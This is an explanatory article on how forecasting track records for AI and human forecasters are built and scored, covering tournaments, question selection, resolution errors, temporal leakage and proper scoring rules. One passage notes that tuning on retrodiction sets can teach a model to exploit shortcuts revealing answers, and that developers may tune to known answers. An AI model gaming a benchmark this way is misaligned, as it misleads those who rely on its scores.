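# Building Track Records to Evaluate AI and Human Forecasters

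## What a forecasting track record is and why AI makes one hard to build

A forecasting track record is a list of predictions recorded before the outcomes were known, along with what happened. Each prediction gives the probability that an event will happen by a deadline, such as a 20% chance that a parliament passes a certain bill by the end of June. "The bill faces headwinds" doesn't count as a forecast here, because its author can claim to have been right whether or not the bill passes.

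People keep such records to learn whose forecasts to trust. Language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, now make forecasts for paying customers. Metaculus, a forecasting website that tests these models, wants to know how far to trust a model's forecast that a risk is too unlikely to worry about. People who predict how AI will develop need the same scrutiny, because policy and funding decisions rely on their forecasts.

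A single outcome can prove a probability forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. If a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance and it happens, the forecast may still have been sound, because events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. Suppose Ana gives an event a 10% chance, Ben gives it 30%, and it does not happen. Ana gave that outcome 90% and Ben gave it 70%, so the result favours Ana by 90 to 70, or about 1.3 to 1, which is very weak evidence. Now suppose they give these same probabilities for twenty unrelated events, and two happen, as expected if Ana's 10% is correct. The eighteen events that don't happen together favour Ana by about 92 to 1. Ben gave each of the two that do happen three times the probability Ana did, which divides those odds by nine. After all twenty events, the evidence favours Ana by about ten to one.

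A forecaster's share of correct answers can't be judged without knowing how hard the questions were, and there is no absolute scale for difficulty. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that a perfect score on questions like whether the sun will rise tomorrow should impress nobody. Evaluators can instead give forecasters the same questions and see who does better.

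### Tournaments, platforms and markets

The method goes back to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed about basic things. He began to collect checkable political and economic predictions from a growing number of experts, then waited to see which came true. His 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* reported that the specialists barely beat chance. In later tournaments, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored from 2011, a small group did much better. Tetlock and Dan Gardner described them in *Superforecasting* (2015), and people with an excellent record in such contests are now called superforecasters, whatever their credentials.

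Much of the work now happens on forecasting platforms, websites where anyone can enter a probability and have it scored once the outcome is known. These platforms provide the largest body of data for comparing humans with AI. Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* reports that the site has collected more than 3.2 million predictions on 22,000 questions over twelve years. Metaculus also selects a group of forecasters, called the Pros, for their records on the site and their history of explaining their reasoning clearly.

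A prediction market gathers bets instead. A typical share pays a dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so its price works as a rough probability. Struct, a site that mirrors market data, showed one market on whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by 22 May 2026. Yes shares traded at 7 cents and No shares at 93 cents, which means traders put the chance at about 7%. Kalshi and Polymarket run markets like this, and in 2026 they became a multi-billion-dollar business. Having money at stake makes traders pay closer attention, but they can also profit by spotting that a question's literal wording differs from what everyone else took it to mean.

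### One question from wording to score

In the first months of 2026, Metaculus ran a tournament for AI forecasters as part of the FutureEval series. The report on that season, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), gives as a typical question whether OpenAI would file a first S-1 with the SEC, the US securities regulator, before 15 March 2026. According to Morningstar, an S-1 is the registration document that a company must file before an IPO, which is its first sale of shares to the public.

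The question's wording specifies a company, an act, a recipient and a date, and each affects how the question resolves. Filing is a different event from listing. Good Judgment Open's *Will shares of OpenAI trade publicly before 1 January 2027?* (2025), a question on another platform, covers listing, which comes later. Under its fine print, an ordinary IPO, a direct listing or a merger with a shell company counts, but trade in tokens or derivatives does not. The word "file" also needs defining. A company may send the regulator a draft S-1 in confidence and revise it in response to comments before making it public, so the question writer has to decide whether a confidential draft counts.

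Each question also has a closing date, after which no forecast is accepted. It can fall long before the event's own deadline. In this tournament, Metaculus released a new question every two hours, day and night, and closed it after ninety minutes, a schedule that suits programs better than people. Ten Pros also forecast about a third of the questions, with three days for each.

From 30 January, anyone could read in Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had begun informal talks with Wall Street banks, had hired finance executives to prepare, and might list before the end of the year. This made a filing in 2026 plausible, but a filing by the middle of March was less likely, since informal talks come early in the process and a company listing late in the year can file well after March. Suppose a forecaster therefore entered 5% for a filing by mid-March.

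Resolution means settling the question under criteria written in advance. Here the public evidence is clear enough to settle it as No, whether or not confidential drafts count. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Preparing to File for an IPO in the Coming Weeks* (2026), published on 20 May, more than two months after the deadline, reported that the company was still preparing a confidential filing. OpenAI announced on 8 June, in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), that it had "recently" submitted one.

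The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No), so lower is better. The outcome here was No, so the 5% forecast scores 0.05² = 0.0025. Someone who had read the same news and said 60% would score 0.6² = 0.36.

The 5% forecaster looks good here, perhaps undeservedly. About two thirds of that season's yes-or-no questions resolved No, so a forecaster who habitually doubted every announcement would have given much the same number without thinking about OpenAI. Distinguishing judgment from habit requires looking at the other questions, and the season had 297 of them that Metaculus could score, after it had annulled another 30.

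### How a language model makes a forecast

A language model only produces text, so to enter a tournament it needs a scaffold, a program that finds information, gives the model the question, and turns its reply into a number. Metaculus's in-house bots use a simple scaffold. The program sends the question to a news-search service, usually AskNews, and gets back summaries of recent articles. It puts these in a fixed prompt of about thirty lines, along with the question, the resolution criteria and today's date. In the prompt, Metaculus asks the model to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in No and one that ends in Yes. Metaculus also reminds the model that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world mostly changes slowly. The model ends its reply with a probability. The program does this five times and submits a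 combination of the five answers.

The names of these bots list their parts. For example, metac-gpt-5-1-high+asknews is OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at a high reasoning setting, with AskNews for research. Outside developers build more elaborate bots. According to its maker, the bot that won the spring season runs several kinds of research in parallel, takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question, and then combines the results of repeated runs. Humans may not intervene once the tournament is under way, and Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* (2026) requires each forecast to include a comment giving the bot's reasoning.

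Companies sell such systems too. The Astral Codex Ten essayist asked one from FutureSearch for the probability that the rate of common colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system divided parts of the problem among three subagents. The run took five minutes, cost $8, and returned an estimate of 7% with 212 sources. Its reasons were that more than 200 viruses cause colds, decades of vaccine work have failed, few people would keep using a nasal spray for a mild illness, and nobody measures colds well enough to confirm a halving. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster said 5 to 10%, depending on how one read the question.

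That agreement is some evidence, but weaker than it seems. All three may have relied on the same published facts and missed the same thing, and nobody can score any of them before 2040.

### Live tests and retrodiction

A model can get recent news through search. Without search, it relies on its training data, for which developers usually give a knowledge cutoff, a date after which the data are supposed to contain nothing. On the OpenAI question, a model whose data ended in late 2025 had to estimate the chances in February from the news. But if someone now asks the March question of a model trained on text from the summer of 2026, its training data quite possibly include the June announcement, so a confident No may be recall rather than a forecast.

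There are therefore two ways to test a model. In a live test, nobody knows the outcome when the forecast is made. In retrodiction, also called pastcasting or backtesting, the tester takes a question that has already settled and has the model answer as if it were an earlier date. The standard example, from Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) in *ForecastBench*, is asking whether a nuclear weapon would be detonated in 2023, which is a fair question even years later for a model whose knowledge stops before the end of that year.

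Retrodiction is attractive because it is fast. A developer with a thousand settled questions can try two versions of a scaffold in a day and keep the better one. Live testing takes months. The spring FutureEval season opened on 7 January, its last questions settled in May, and Wilson's report came out on 2 September. The best in-house bot in that report ran GPT-5.1, but the Metaculus leaderboard now lists GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. A live record always describes a forecaster that is some months old, and AI changes a lot in that time.

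Retrodiction cannot guarantee that the model was really forecasting. Temporal leakage occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the forecaster, and a stated training cutoff does not fully prevent it. As Karger and colleagues explain, people usually estimate cutoffs from the date range of the text used in the first and largest stage of training. The estimate can be off, and later tuning can add newer facts. Search can also cause leakage, because a bot with live web access that is told to imagine it is February can still find an article from June. Sets of resolved questions become outdated, too. A set published in 2024 used questions resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, and the newest models soon had cutoffs later than all of them. A developer who can see the answers also has a financial motive to tune a system until it scores well on them.

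Karger and colleagues built ForecastBench to avoid this problem. Every two weeks it releases 1,000 questions about things that have not happened yet, from nine sources that include prediction markets and economic statistics, and developers have 24 hours to submit their models' forecasts. Metaculus calls its own tests "guaranteed leak-proof" for the same reason. That is fair for the outcomes, but other information can still leak in a live test, so Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots, which could have copied them.

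Developers sensibly use both methods. Bot makers who answered a Metaculus survey after the spring season recommended practicing on real settled questions but warned against trusting naive backtests. Retrodiction is probably best used to choose between designs, with a live test to check whether the choice was good.

### Rare events, distant deadlines and known answers

Many live track records now exist for forecasts of elections, petrol prices and company filings, and the best bots are close to the best people on these questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pros were ahead by a margin too small to distinguish from luck. The questions that people most want answered about AI are of a different kind.

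Many questions about AI concern events that happen once or never. The Astral Codex Ten essayist asked both commercial systems for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen 2.2%. The second figure is more than double the first, which matters to somebody deciding whether to spend money on such a treaty. But if no treaty comes, that result will barely favour either forecast. Ana needed twenty questions to pull ahead of Ben by ten to one. Separating 1% from 2.2% by the same margin would take about 550 questions, and there will not be 550 such treaties to ask about. The essayist, who wants the treaty, decided that the question lay outside what these systems are good at. That may be correct, but anyone would like to believe it about an unwelcome forecast, and there is no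 track record to check it against.

It is also unclear whether skill at forecasting ordinary questions carries over to AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls the field an anomaly where techniques that work elsewhere fail and the best human and machine forecasters have underestimated progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year (one of a few famous mathematical problems with a million-dollar prize). AI had solved one by November. A single forecast proves little, but Alexander's case rests on forecasters missing in the same direction every year.

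Another obstacle is that by the time a model's long-range track record is complete, people will be using newer models. Some ForecastBench questions have eight forecast horizons, from seven days to ten years. The superforecasters who provide its human baseline answered in 2024, so their ten-year forecasts resolve in 2034. The models in that first round included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had successors long before even the three-year forecasts were due to resolve.

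A forecaster may also already know the answer. When a model does, it is usually because its training data or search results postdate the outcome. People can know because of their position. A company and its bankers know about a confidential filing before the public does, and an insider who bets on it builds a record that doesn't measure foresight. Knowing the outcome can also bias graders. Someone who grades the written reasoning behind old forecasts, and knows that OpenAI had not filed by March, will tend to find the cautious argument wise and the bold one careless, regardless of how good either was in February.

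## Choosing the questions and settling the answers

Whoever chooses the questions can bias a track record with hindsight before any grading starts. Questions that are easy to write and settle also tend to crowd out the rest.

### Where questions come from

On Metaculus, any registered user can propose a question, and moderators pick and edit the best ones. Metaculus wants questions about concrete facts, so it calls "When will the United States collapse?" a poor question and suggests asking for the country's 2050 score in a named report on political freedom. It rejects most questions that its staff would need more than about fifteen minutes to settle. Questions written by people can cover almost anything, including AI, but they take time to write, and the fifteen-minute limit favours events that end in an official announcement or a published number.

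Prediction markets supply far more questions, about whatever people like to bet on. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) collected 802,863 settled Polymarket markets. Cryptocurrency and finance made up 45% of them, sports 28%, and politics and media 2.5%. A single template, on whether a cryptocurrency's price would go up or down in a fifteen-minute window, produced 343,098 of the markets. Manifold, where people bet play money, has many questions about its users' own lives, such as whether the question's author will go to the gym today.

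Test makers therefore filter questions heavily. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) uses 150 questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, all closing within 14 days. It excludes markets that had vague rules, closed within 48 hours, or were priced below 10% or above 90%, and it keeps at most one question per event. The price filter leaves questions that are uncertain enough that the opening market prices had a Brier score of 0.215, not far below the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. But that filter also removes everything traders consider unlikely, which would include most questions about catastrophes.

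Templates turn a data series into questions by filling in blanks. In one ForecastBench template, the question is whether a given country will have more conflict events of a given type in the next 30 days than its monthly average over the past year. A program can write thousands of these, for dates a week or ten years ahead, and settle them by looking up the latest figure. Karger and colleagues had 4,375 template questions in their first question bank, 3,220 of them from one conflict database. They sample equally from each source so that conflict questions don't dominate the sets they release. Even so, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) object in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that such questions mostly test how well a forecaster extrapolates a few specific series. Templates also can't cover events that nobody tracks in a regular series.

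Language models can write questions about nearly anything in the news. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at FutureSearch that started with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. An agent with web access proposed up to seven rough questions per text, and another added precise criteria, which produced 14,073 questions. Other agents then graded each question for quality, clarity and whether a program could settle it. Bosse and colleagues kept only the questions with top marks on all three and removed duplicates, which left 1,499.

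The agents wrote these questions in the autumn of 2025 about events due by the end of that year, so nobody knew the answers at the time. The set leans toward regulation, government, markets and diplomacy, and none of its twelve topic groups is about AI. Many questions are about whether a plan announced by a large institution will happen within three months. The answer to these is almost always No, which a forecaster could exploit.

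### Questions that fail to settle

Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the question is unclear. Neither kind counts toward a score. Some annulled questions had criteria that didn't cover what happened. Others rested on an unstated assumption that proved false, such as that an agency would keep measuring something the same way. A few had clear criteria for resolving Yes but none for resolving No.

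Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions it asked in the spring 2026 FutureEval season, or about 9%. The site's historical rate is about 8%, according to Bosse and colleagues.

Ambiguous wording is a particular danger in questions about AI. In April 2026, Kalshi had a market on the month's top AI model that didn't specify which ranking would decide it. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) notes that well-known leaderboards can disagree on the same day, so the outcome depended on which one Kalshi chose. The researchers excluded the market from their test.

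The data needed to settle a question can also be missing. When a human expert checked 100 of the FutureSearch questions, three had to be annulled. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the permitted sources never published the figures for the other two.

It can be even harder to show that something did not happen. A US attack on Greenland would have been widely reported, so a lack of news stories is good evidence that there wasn't one. But one FutureSearch question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list, under particular executive orders, by a certain date. A lack of news stories proves little about that, so somebody has to search the list. The automated resolver got this question wrong.

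Polymarket's overall figures look much better, but most of its questions settle from a price or a sports result, so those figures are poor evidence that its political or AI questions are equally free of disputes. Anyone can challenge a proposed outcome there, and Mahrous and Di Pietro found challenges in only 0.31% of the markets whose dispute history they could see. The rate was 0.15% where the source was a sports official, 1.01% where the researchers could identify no source, and 1.64% for markets on whether a public figure or news outlet would mention a certain word.

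### Error rates of automated resolvers

The FutureSearch expert took an average of 13 minutes to settle each question carefully by hand, even with AI help. Settling the full set this way would have taken more than 300 hours, so Bosse and colleagues automated the work. Three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer. They disagreed on 131 questions, which an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 then settled.

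The expert found four errors in the sample of 100 questions. The system had settled one question as Yes that should have been No and another as No that should have been Yes, and it had failed to annul two of the three questions that needed annulling. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate that the resolver is wrong on 4.9% of questions, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 9.8%. They also estimate that 3.9% of generated questions need annulling, with an interval of 1.1% to 8.4%. They present this as better than Metaculus's 8%, but the sample is too small to establish that. Outside forecasters who rated 149 of the questions judged 8% of them ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

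The accuracy of other automated resolvers also varies by subject. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) cites a system from Chainlink Labs that was 99.7% accurate on sports but only 84–85% accurate on politics and cryptocurrency. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) found that models with web access agreed with the final ruling on about 90% of Polymarket questions already in dispute. The models could not reliably predict which questions would be disputed.

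Even a few resolution errors matter because they worsen the scores of confident forecasters the most. Suppose a forecaster gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen, and the resolver wrongly records a Yes. The Brier score for that question is 0.96 instead of 0.0004. One such mistake per hundred questions worsens the average by almost 0.01. For a forecaster who said 30%, the same mistake adds only 0.004. In FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), the company's system beat the best single model in its comparison by 0.010, so errors of this size can affect comparisons between good forecasters who differ in confidence.

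A stricter approach is to discard every question whose answer a second resolver can't confirm. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) generated 4,763 questions from news and discarded 2,095 because a model with web access could not settle them or disagreed with the original answer. This probably removes many mistakes, but it tilts the remaining set toward events that the press reported clearly.

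### Answers that the selection gives away

Paleka and colleagues explain a flaw in retrodiction. If a tester keeps only questions that have already been settled, a question about whether something will happen by a date still in the future can be in the set only if the event has already happened. A model that knows how the tester built the set can answer Yes without knowing anything about the subject. They illustrate this with a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humanity will find alien life before 2040 and promises to grade the answer on the spot. The answer must be Yes, because in 2035 nobody could yet know that it was No.

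The trick can also produce a No. In 2021, someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if a tester used the question in 2025 with an answer already settled, that answer had to be No.

Paleka and colleagues found questions in published test sets that could be answered just by knowing they had settled early. The 2024 set by Halawi and colleagues included one on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, and at least 3.8% of the set had settled early in this way. In PROPHET, a 2025 set, at least 10% of questions were trivial for anyone who knew they had settled by August 2024. There is no proof that any model exploited this, but a developer who tunes a system on such a set may unintentionally train it to use this shortcut.

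The same selection makes honest forecasters look worse than they are. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 unrelated events a 20% chance of happening within ten years. After five years, about ten have happened and ninety questions are still open. Someone who collects only the settled questions finds that all ten resolved Yes and concludes that 20% was far too low. The average Brier score on those ten is 0.64, but on all 100 questions, after ten years, it would be about 0.16.

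Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, measured this bias on Metaculus. Of 2,018 settled yes-or-no questions, only 35 had a deadline later than the day he collected the data. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did in 2021. Including those 35 questions raised the rate at which events happened, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. That is a noticeable shift from 1.7% of the questions, and the bias could be much larger in a set with more long-range questions. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) warns that sorting questions by how soon each event happened brings the bias back, even in a record that leaves out questions whose deadlines haven't passed.

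### Questions written after the fact

When a model writes questions from articles that already report the outcome, it mostly asks about things that happened, because news seldom covers what failed to happen. One question in Daily Oracle, a set that Dai, Teehan and Ren generated from daily news, is whether a body would be found in a trash can on one particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that in October. A forecaster who knew nothing else should put the probability near 0%, but one who knows that the questions come from news reports should answer Yes, since the question was probably written because a body was found.

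Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of that set is too specific in this way, though they call the estimate subjective. As a more objective test, they trained a small language model from 2021 on earlier questions from the set and gave it no news. It picked the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The same method reached only 55% on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and 59% on those from Manifold, both balanced so that guessing would give 50%.

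Hindsight also leaves some questions out. If a company closes early in 2025, few later articles mention it, so nobody generates a question about its revenue that autumn. A forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have faced that question, and the answer would have been zero.

Careful editing removes some of this. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, generated about 745,000 questions from 248,321 articles to train a forecasting model. A second model rejected 60% of the questions, most often because the article didn't clearly support the answer. Over 40% of the questions selected after that still gave away the answer in their text, so the second model rewrote them. After all the filtering, 7% of the original questions remained.

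Even after rewriting, questions reveal which events turned out to matter. One sample question asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. Chandak and colleagues let their forecaster read news only up to a month before the outcome, but the forecaster can tell from the question that a new prime minister is coming.

### What the mix of questions does to a score

In the spring FutureEval season, 67% of yes-or-no questions resolved No, but this share varies a lot between question sets and affects what a Brier score means. A forecaster who knows only the share of questions that resolve Yes, and gives it as the probability every time, gets a Brier score of that share times one minus the share. About 29% of the FutureSearch questions resolved Yes, so this baseline score is 0.21, and Gemini 3 Pro did far better with 0.134. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) uses a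 pool of 734 settled questions from forecasting platforms, of which only 15% resolved Yes, so the baseline for that pool is 0.13.

Topic and horizon limit how much we can learn from even a good score about long-range AI questions. ForecastBench uses its longer horizons only for template questions, which come from data series. Paleka and colleagues counted 259 science and technology questions in its bank, only one of which came from a data series. Its long-range results will therefore be mostly about topics such as share prices, temperatures and armed conflict. They are also slow to arrive. In the evaluation for *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), only the 7-, 30- and 90-day horizons had passed.

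Retrodiction doesn't fill the gap, because it needs questions that settled after the model's training data ended. Developers now release models sooner after that date, which leaves less time for anything slow to happen. Developers also like questions that settle quickly because they can learn from them sooner. Metaculus' *MiniBench* offers two-week tournaments with automated questions for this purpose, with an acknowledged loss of quality.

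Forecasting skill at one horizon may not carry over to a horizon just a month longer. FutureSearch ran Claude Opus 4.8 in two scaffolds and found no difference on questions 30 days ahead. At 60 days, one scaffold scored 0.154 and the other about 0.145. If forecasters can perform equally at one month and differently at two, a ranking based on 14-day questions is weak evidence about who will be right about AI in 2035.

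### Selection rules that reduce the bias

The simplest protection is to fix the list of questions before anyone knows the answers, and then report the status of each one. Tao and colleagues did this and reported that, of their 150 questions, 144 had settled, one had been cancelled and five had not yet settled. For older questions, a tester can sample by creation date, such as by taking every question a platform opened in March 2025, whether or not it has settled.

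Some of those questions will have future deadlines. Lehmann proposes scoring only questions whose scheduled deadline has passed, and setting aside the others even if they settled early. Paleka and colleagues likewise want every possible answer to be checkable on the day of the test. This keeps early settlement from giving away the answer, but it discards real outcomes and leaves even fewer long-range questions.

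Until a market question settles, Karger and colleagues score each forecast by its squared distance from the crowd's latest probability. Including unsettled questions avoids favouring events that happen early, but a model can score well by copying the crowd. A model whose forecast is better than the crowd's loses points for the difference until the question settles, which could take many years for long-range questions about AI.

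Lehmann prefers to ask up front for a probability for each year rather than a single probability that something will happen by 2040. By 2030, evaluators could score the forecasts for every year so far, including years when nothing happened.

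## Scoring rules that reward honest probabilities

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. Forecasters who know the rule can shape their forecasts to suit it, as weather forecasters did long before forecasting tournaments existed. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that it was often easier to predict how different forecasts would affect the score than to predict the weather. He wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to misreport what they thought.

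### Scores that allow or reward exaggeration

The most familiar score is the percentage of correct answers, which counts a forecast as right if it gave more than 50% to what happened. Forecasts of 51% and 99% therefore get the same score. A forecaster who believes an event is 60% likely loses nothing by saying 100%, so readers can't tell whether the forecaster slightly favored an outcome or was nearly certain of it.

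A linear score, which awards the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, rewards exaggeration. Under this rule, a forecast of 80% scores 0.8 if the event happens. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates the problem with the question of whether a fair die will land on six. An honest forecaster says 17% and scores 0.72 on average, while someone who says 5% averages 0.80. Saying 0% would average 0.83. In general, if the event has probability q and the forecaster reports p, the expected score is qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). This is linear in p, so the best report is always 0% or 100% unless q is exactly one half. Average absolute error has the same fault because it equals one minus the average linear score.

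A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting a probability other than the one they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Percentage correct is proper but not strictly proper, and the linear score is not proper.

### Why the Brier and log scores are strictly proper

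Suppose an event has probability q and a forecaster reports p. With probability q it happens and the Brier score is (1 − p)². Otherwise the score is p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term is the same whatever the forecaster reports. The rest is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so misreporting worsens the average score by exactly (p − q)². For example, forecasting 30% for events that have a 10% chance worsens the score by an average of 0.04 per question. If q is instead the forecaster's belief, the same algebra shows that reporting q gives the best score the forecaster can expect.

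The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and higher is better. Gneiting and Raftery trace it back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. A forecaster who reports p expects q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and one who reports q expects the same expression with q in place of p. The difference is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Statisticians call this the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It measures how strongly, on average, the outcomes will favour q over p, in logarithms of odds. When Ana correctly gave 10% to a series of events and Ben gave 30%, the divergence was 0.116 per question. Over twenty questions that totals 2.33, and e raised to 2.33 is about ten, which gives the ten-to-one odds in Ana's favour.

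Misreporting always worsens the expected score because ln x is never more than x − 1 and equals it only when x is 1. Applying this inequality to q/p and (1 − q)/(1 − p), then weighting the results by p and 1 − p, shows that minus the divergence is at most (q − p) + (p − q), which is zero. The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when p equals q.

### How tournament rules can undo this

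A contest can use a strictly proper rule and still reward something other than honest probabilities. Many platforms average a forecaster's score over the time a question is open, which distorts incentives if the question can resolve early in only one way. Metaculus gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. A landing would resolve the question as Yes immediately, but it can't resolve as No until the deadline.

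Suppose there is a 20% chance of a landing exactly halfway through the question's scheduled period, and no chance of one at any other time. If the score is averaged only until the question settles, the forecast from the first half determines the whole score if there is a landing, but only half of it if there isn't. A forecaster then gets the best expected score by reporting 33% in the first half instead of 20%, because Yes has a weight of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and No has a weight of 0.8 × ½ = 0.4. Metaculus fixes this by always averaging over the full scheduled period, with scores of zero for the time after an early settlement. Some forecasters are puzzled to get a small score when they were right.

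Prizes can distort incentives too. Metaculus divides tournament money in proportion to the square of each entrant's total peer score, a log-based score relative to the other entrants. Entrants with a negative total get nothing. The scheme is meant to encourage people to forecast early and on every question, but squaring makes a gain worth more than an equal loss, which favours gambling. Metaculus calls the scheme "essentially proper" only for tournaments with enough independent questions, where a gamble on any one of them matters little.

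### Splitting the Brier score

Two forecasters can get the same Brier score for different reasons. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts that were poorly calibrated. When forecasters gave rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained only half the time. He also pointed out that good calibration isn't enough to make forecasts useful, since a forecaster can achieve it by giving the usual frequency of rain every day.

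The meteorologist Allan Murphy separated these qualities in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). His method groups together all the forecasts that gave the same probability and compares each group with what happened:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability stated in each group and the frequency observed there, so lower is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the overall frequency, so higher is better. Because "resolution" also means the settling of a question, many forecasting researchers call this measure refinement instead. Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by giving the overall frequency every time, so it depends only on the questions.

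Take ten invented forecasts, five of 10% and five of 80%. Four of the ten events happen.

| Forecast | Questions | Events that happened | Observed frequency | Squared gap from forecast | Squared gap from overall 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The calibration error is 0.025, the refinement is 0.04, and the uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The Brier score is therefore 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.225, the same as the average of the ten squared errors. Someone who said 40% every time would have perfect calibration, no refinement and a worse score of 0.24. If the forecaster had said 20% and 60% instead of 10% and 80%, the calibration error would be zero and the score would be 0.20.

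Telling this forecaster to be less bold would be a mistake. With five questions in a group, the observed frequency can only be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on, never 10%. If the true chances were exactly 10% and 80%, luck alone would produce an average calibration error of 0.025 on ten such questions, the same as the error here.

### What the split shows about AI forecasters

BTF-2, a retrodiction test from FutureSearch, has enough questions to make the split informative. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) gave four agents the same simple prompt and let them do their own research. Three answered all 1,417 questions, and Grok answered 1,300 because of technical failures. The last column below subtracts the calibration error from the Brier score to show what each agent would have scored with its calibration fully corrected.

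| Agent | Brier score | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score without calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 0.073 | 0.126 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.012 | 0.067 | 0.131 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.057 | 0.141 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.039 | 0.162 |

The uncertainty term is about 0.20 in every row, so the agents' scores differ because of calibration and refinement. Gemini trails Opus by 0.012, and slightly more than half of that gap comes from calibration. GPT-5.4 trails mostly because of refinement. Grok has the best calibration of the four but the worst score, because its forecasts were much less effective at separating events that happened from events that didn't. When forecasts are grouped by probability, the share of events that happened in a group typically differs from the overall share by about 20 percentage points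 for Grok and 27 for Opus.

Liptay and colleagues compare Grok to a meteorologist who always forecasts London's usual chance of rain without looking at a radar. The comparison explains how a forecaster can be last in accuracy and first in calibration, but it goes too far, since a forecaster who always gave the usual rate would have scored about 0.20 on these questions.

Poor calibration is much easier to fix than poor resolution, so it matters which one is causing a bad score. Forecast-verification specialists Zhu and Ebert explain that statistical correction can repair calibration afterwards but can't improve resolution. If an agent's 80% forecasts come true 60% of the time, its developer can replace 80% with 60%. But if an agent gives 30% both to events that will happen and to events that won't, replacing that number can't separate them. The last column is a best case, though, because a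 developer has to learn the correction from earlier questions, and it may not fit new ones.

In a second experiment, Liptay and colleagues gave all four models the same research summaries and did not let them search. GPT-5.4's refinement rose from 0.057 to 0.068, so the summaries apparently held useful information that it had missed on its own. But its calibration error rose by more, from 0.010 to 0.026, so its Brier score worsened slightly to 0.156. The Brier score alone would have suggested that the summaries didn't help. Calibration got worse for all four models, and Liptay and colleagues don't know why.

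Liptay and colleagues' own best system scored 0.119 on 1,367 of the questions. A plain average of four agent runs, two by Opus and one each by Gemini and GPT-5.4, scored 0.125 on the same questions. Both had a refinement of 0.081, so the system's advantage was nearly all calibration. The system included a correction based on past calibration curves. Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that it may be overfitted to these questions, so the advantage could shrink on new ones.

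Newer models also differ more in calibration than in overall accuracy. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tested eight models on 287 questions and measured the average absolute gap between stated probability and observed frequency. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had almost the same accuracy, but the gap was 11 percentage points for Opus and about 6 for Astra. Since they faced the same questions, Opus probably made up for its worse calibration by better separating events that happened from those that didn't. Letting models search reduced the gap for seven of the eight. The exception, the small open model Qwen3.6-35B, became more accurate but less well calibrated.

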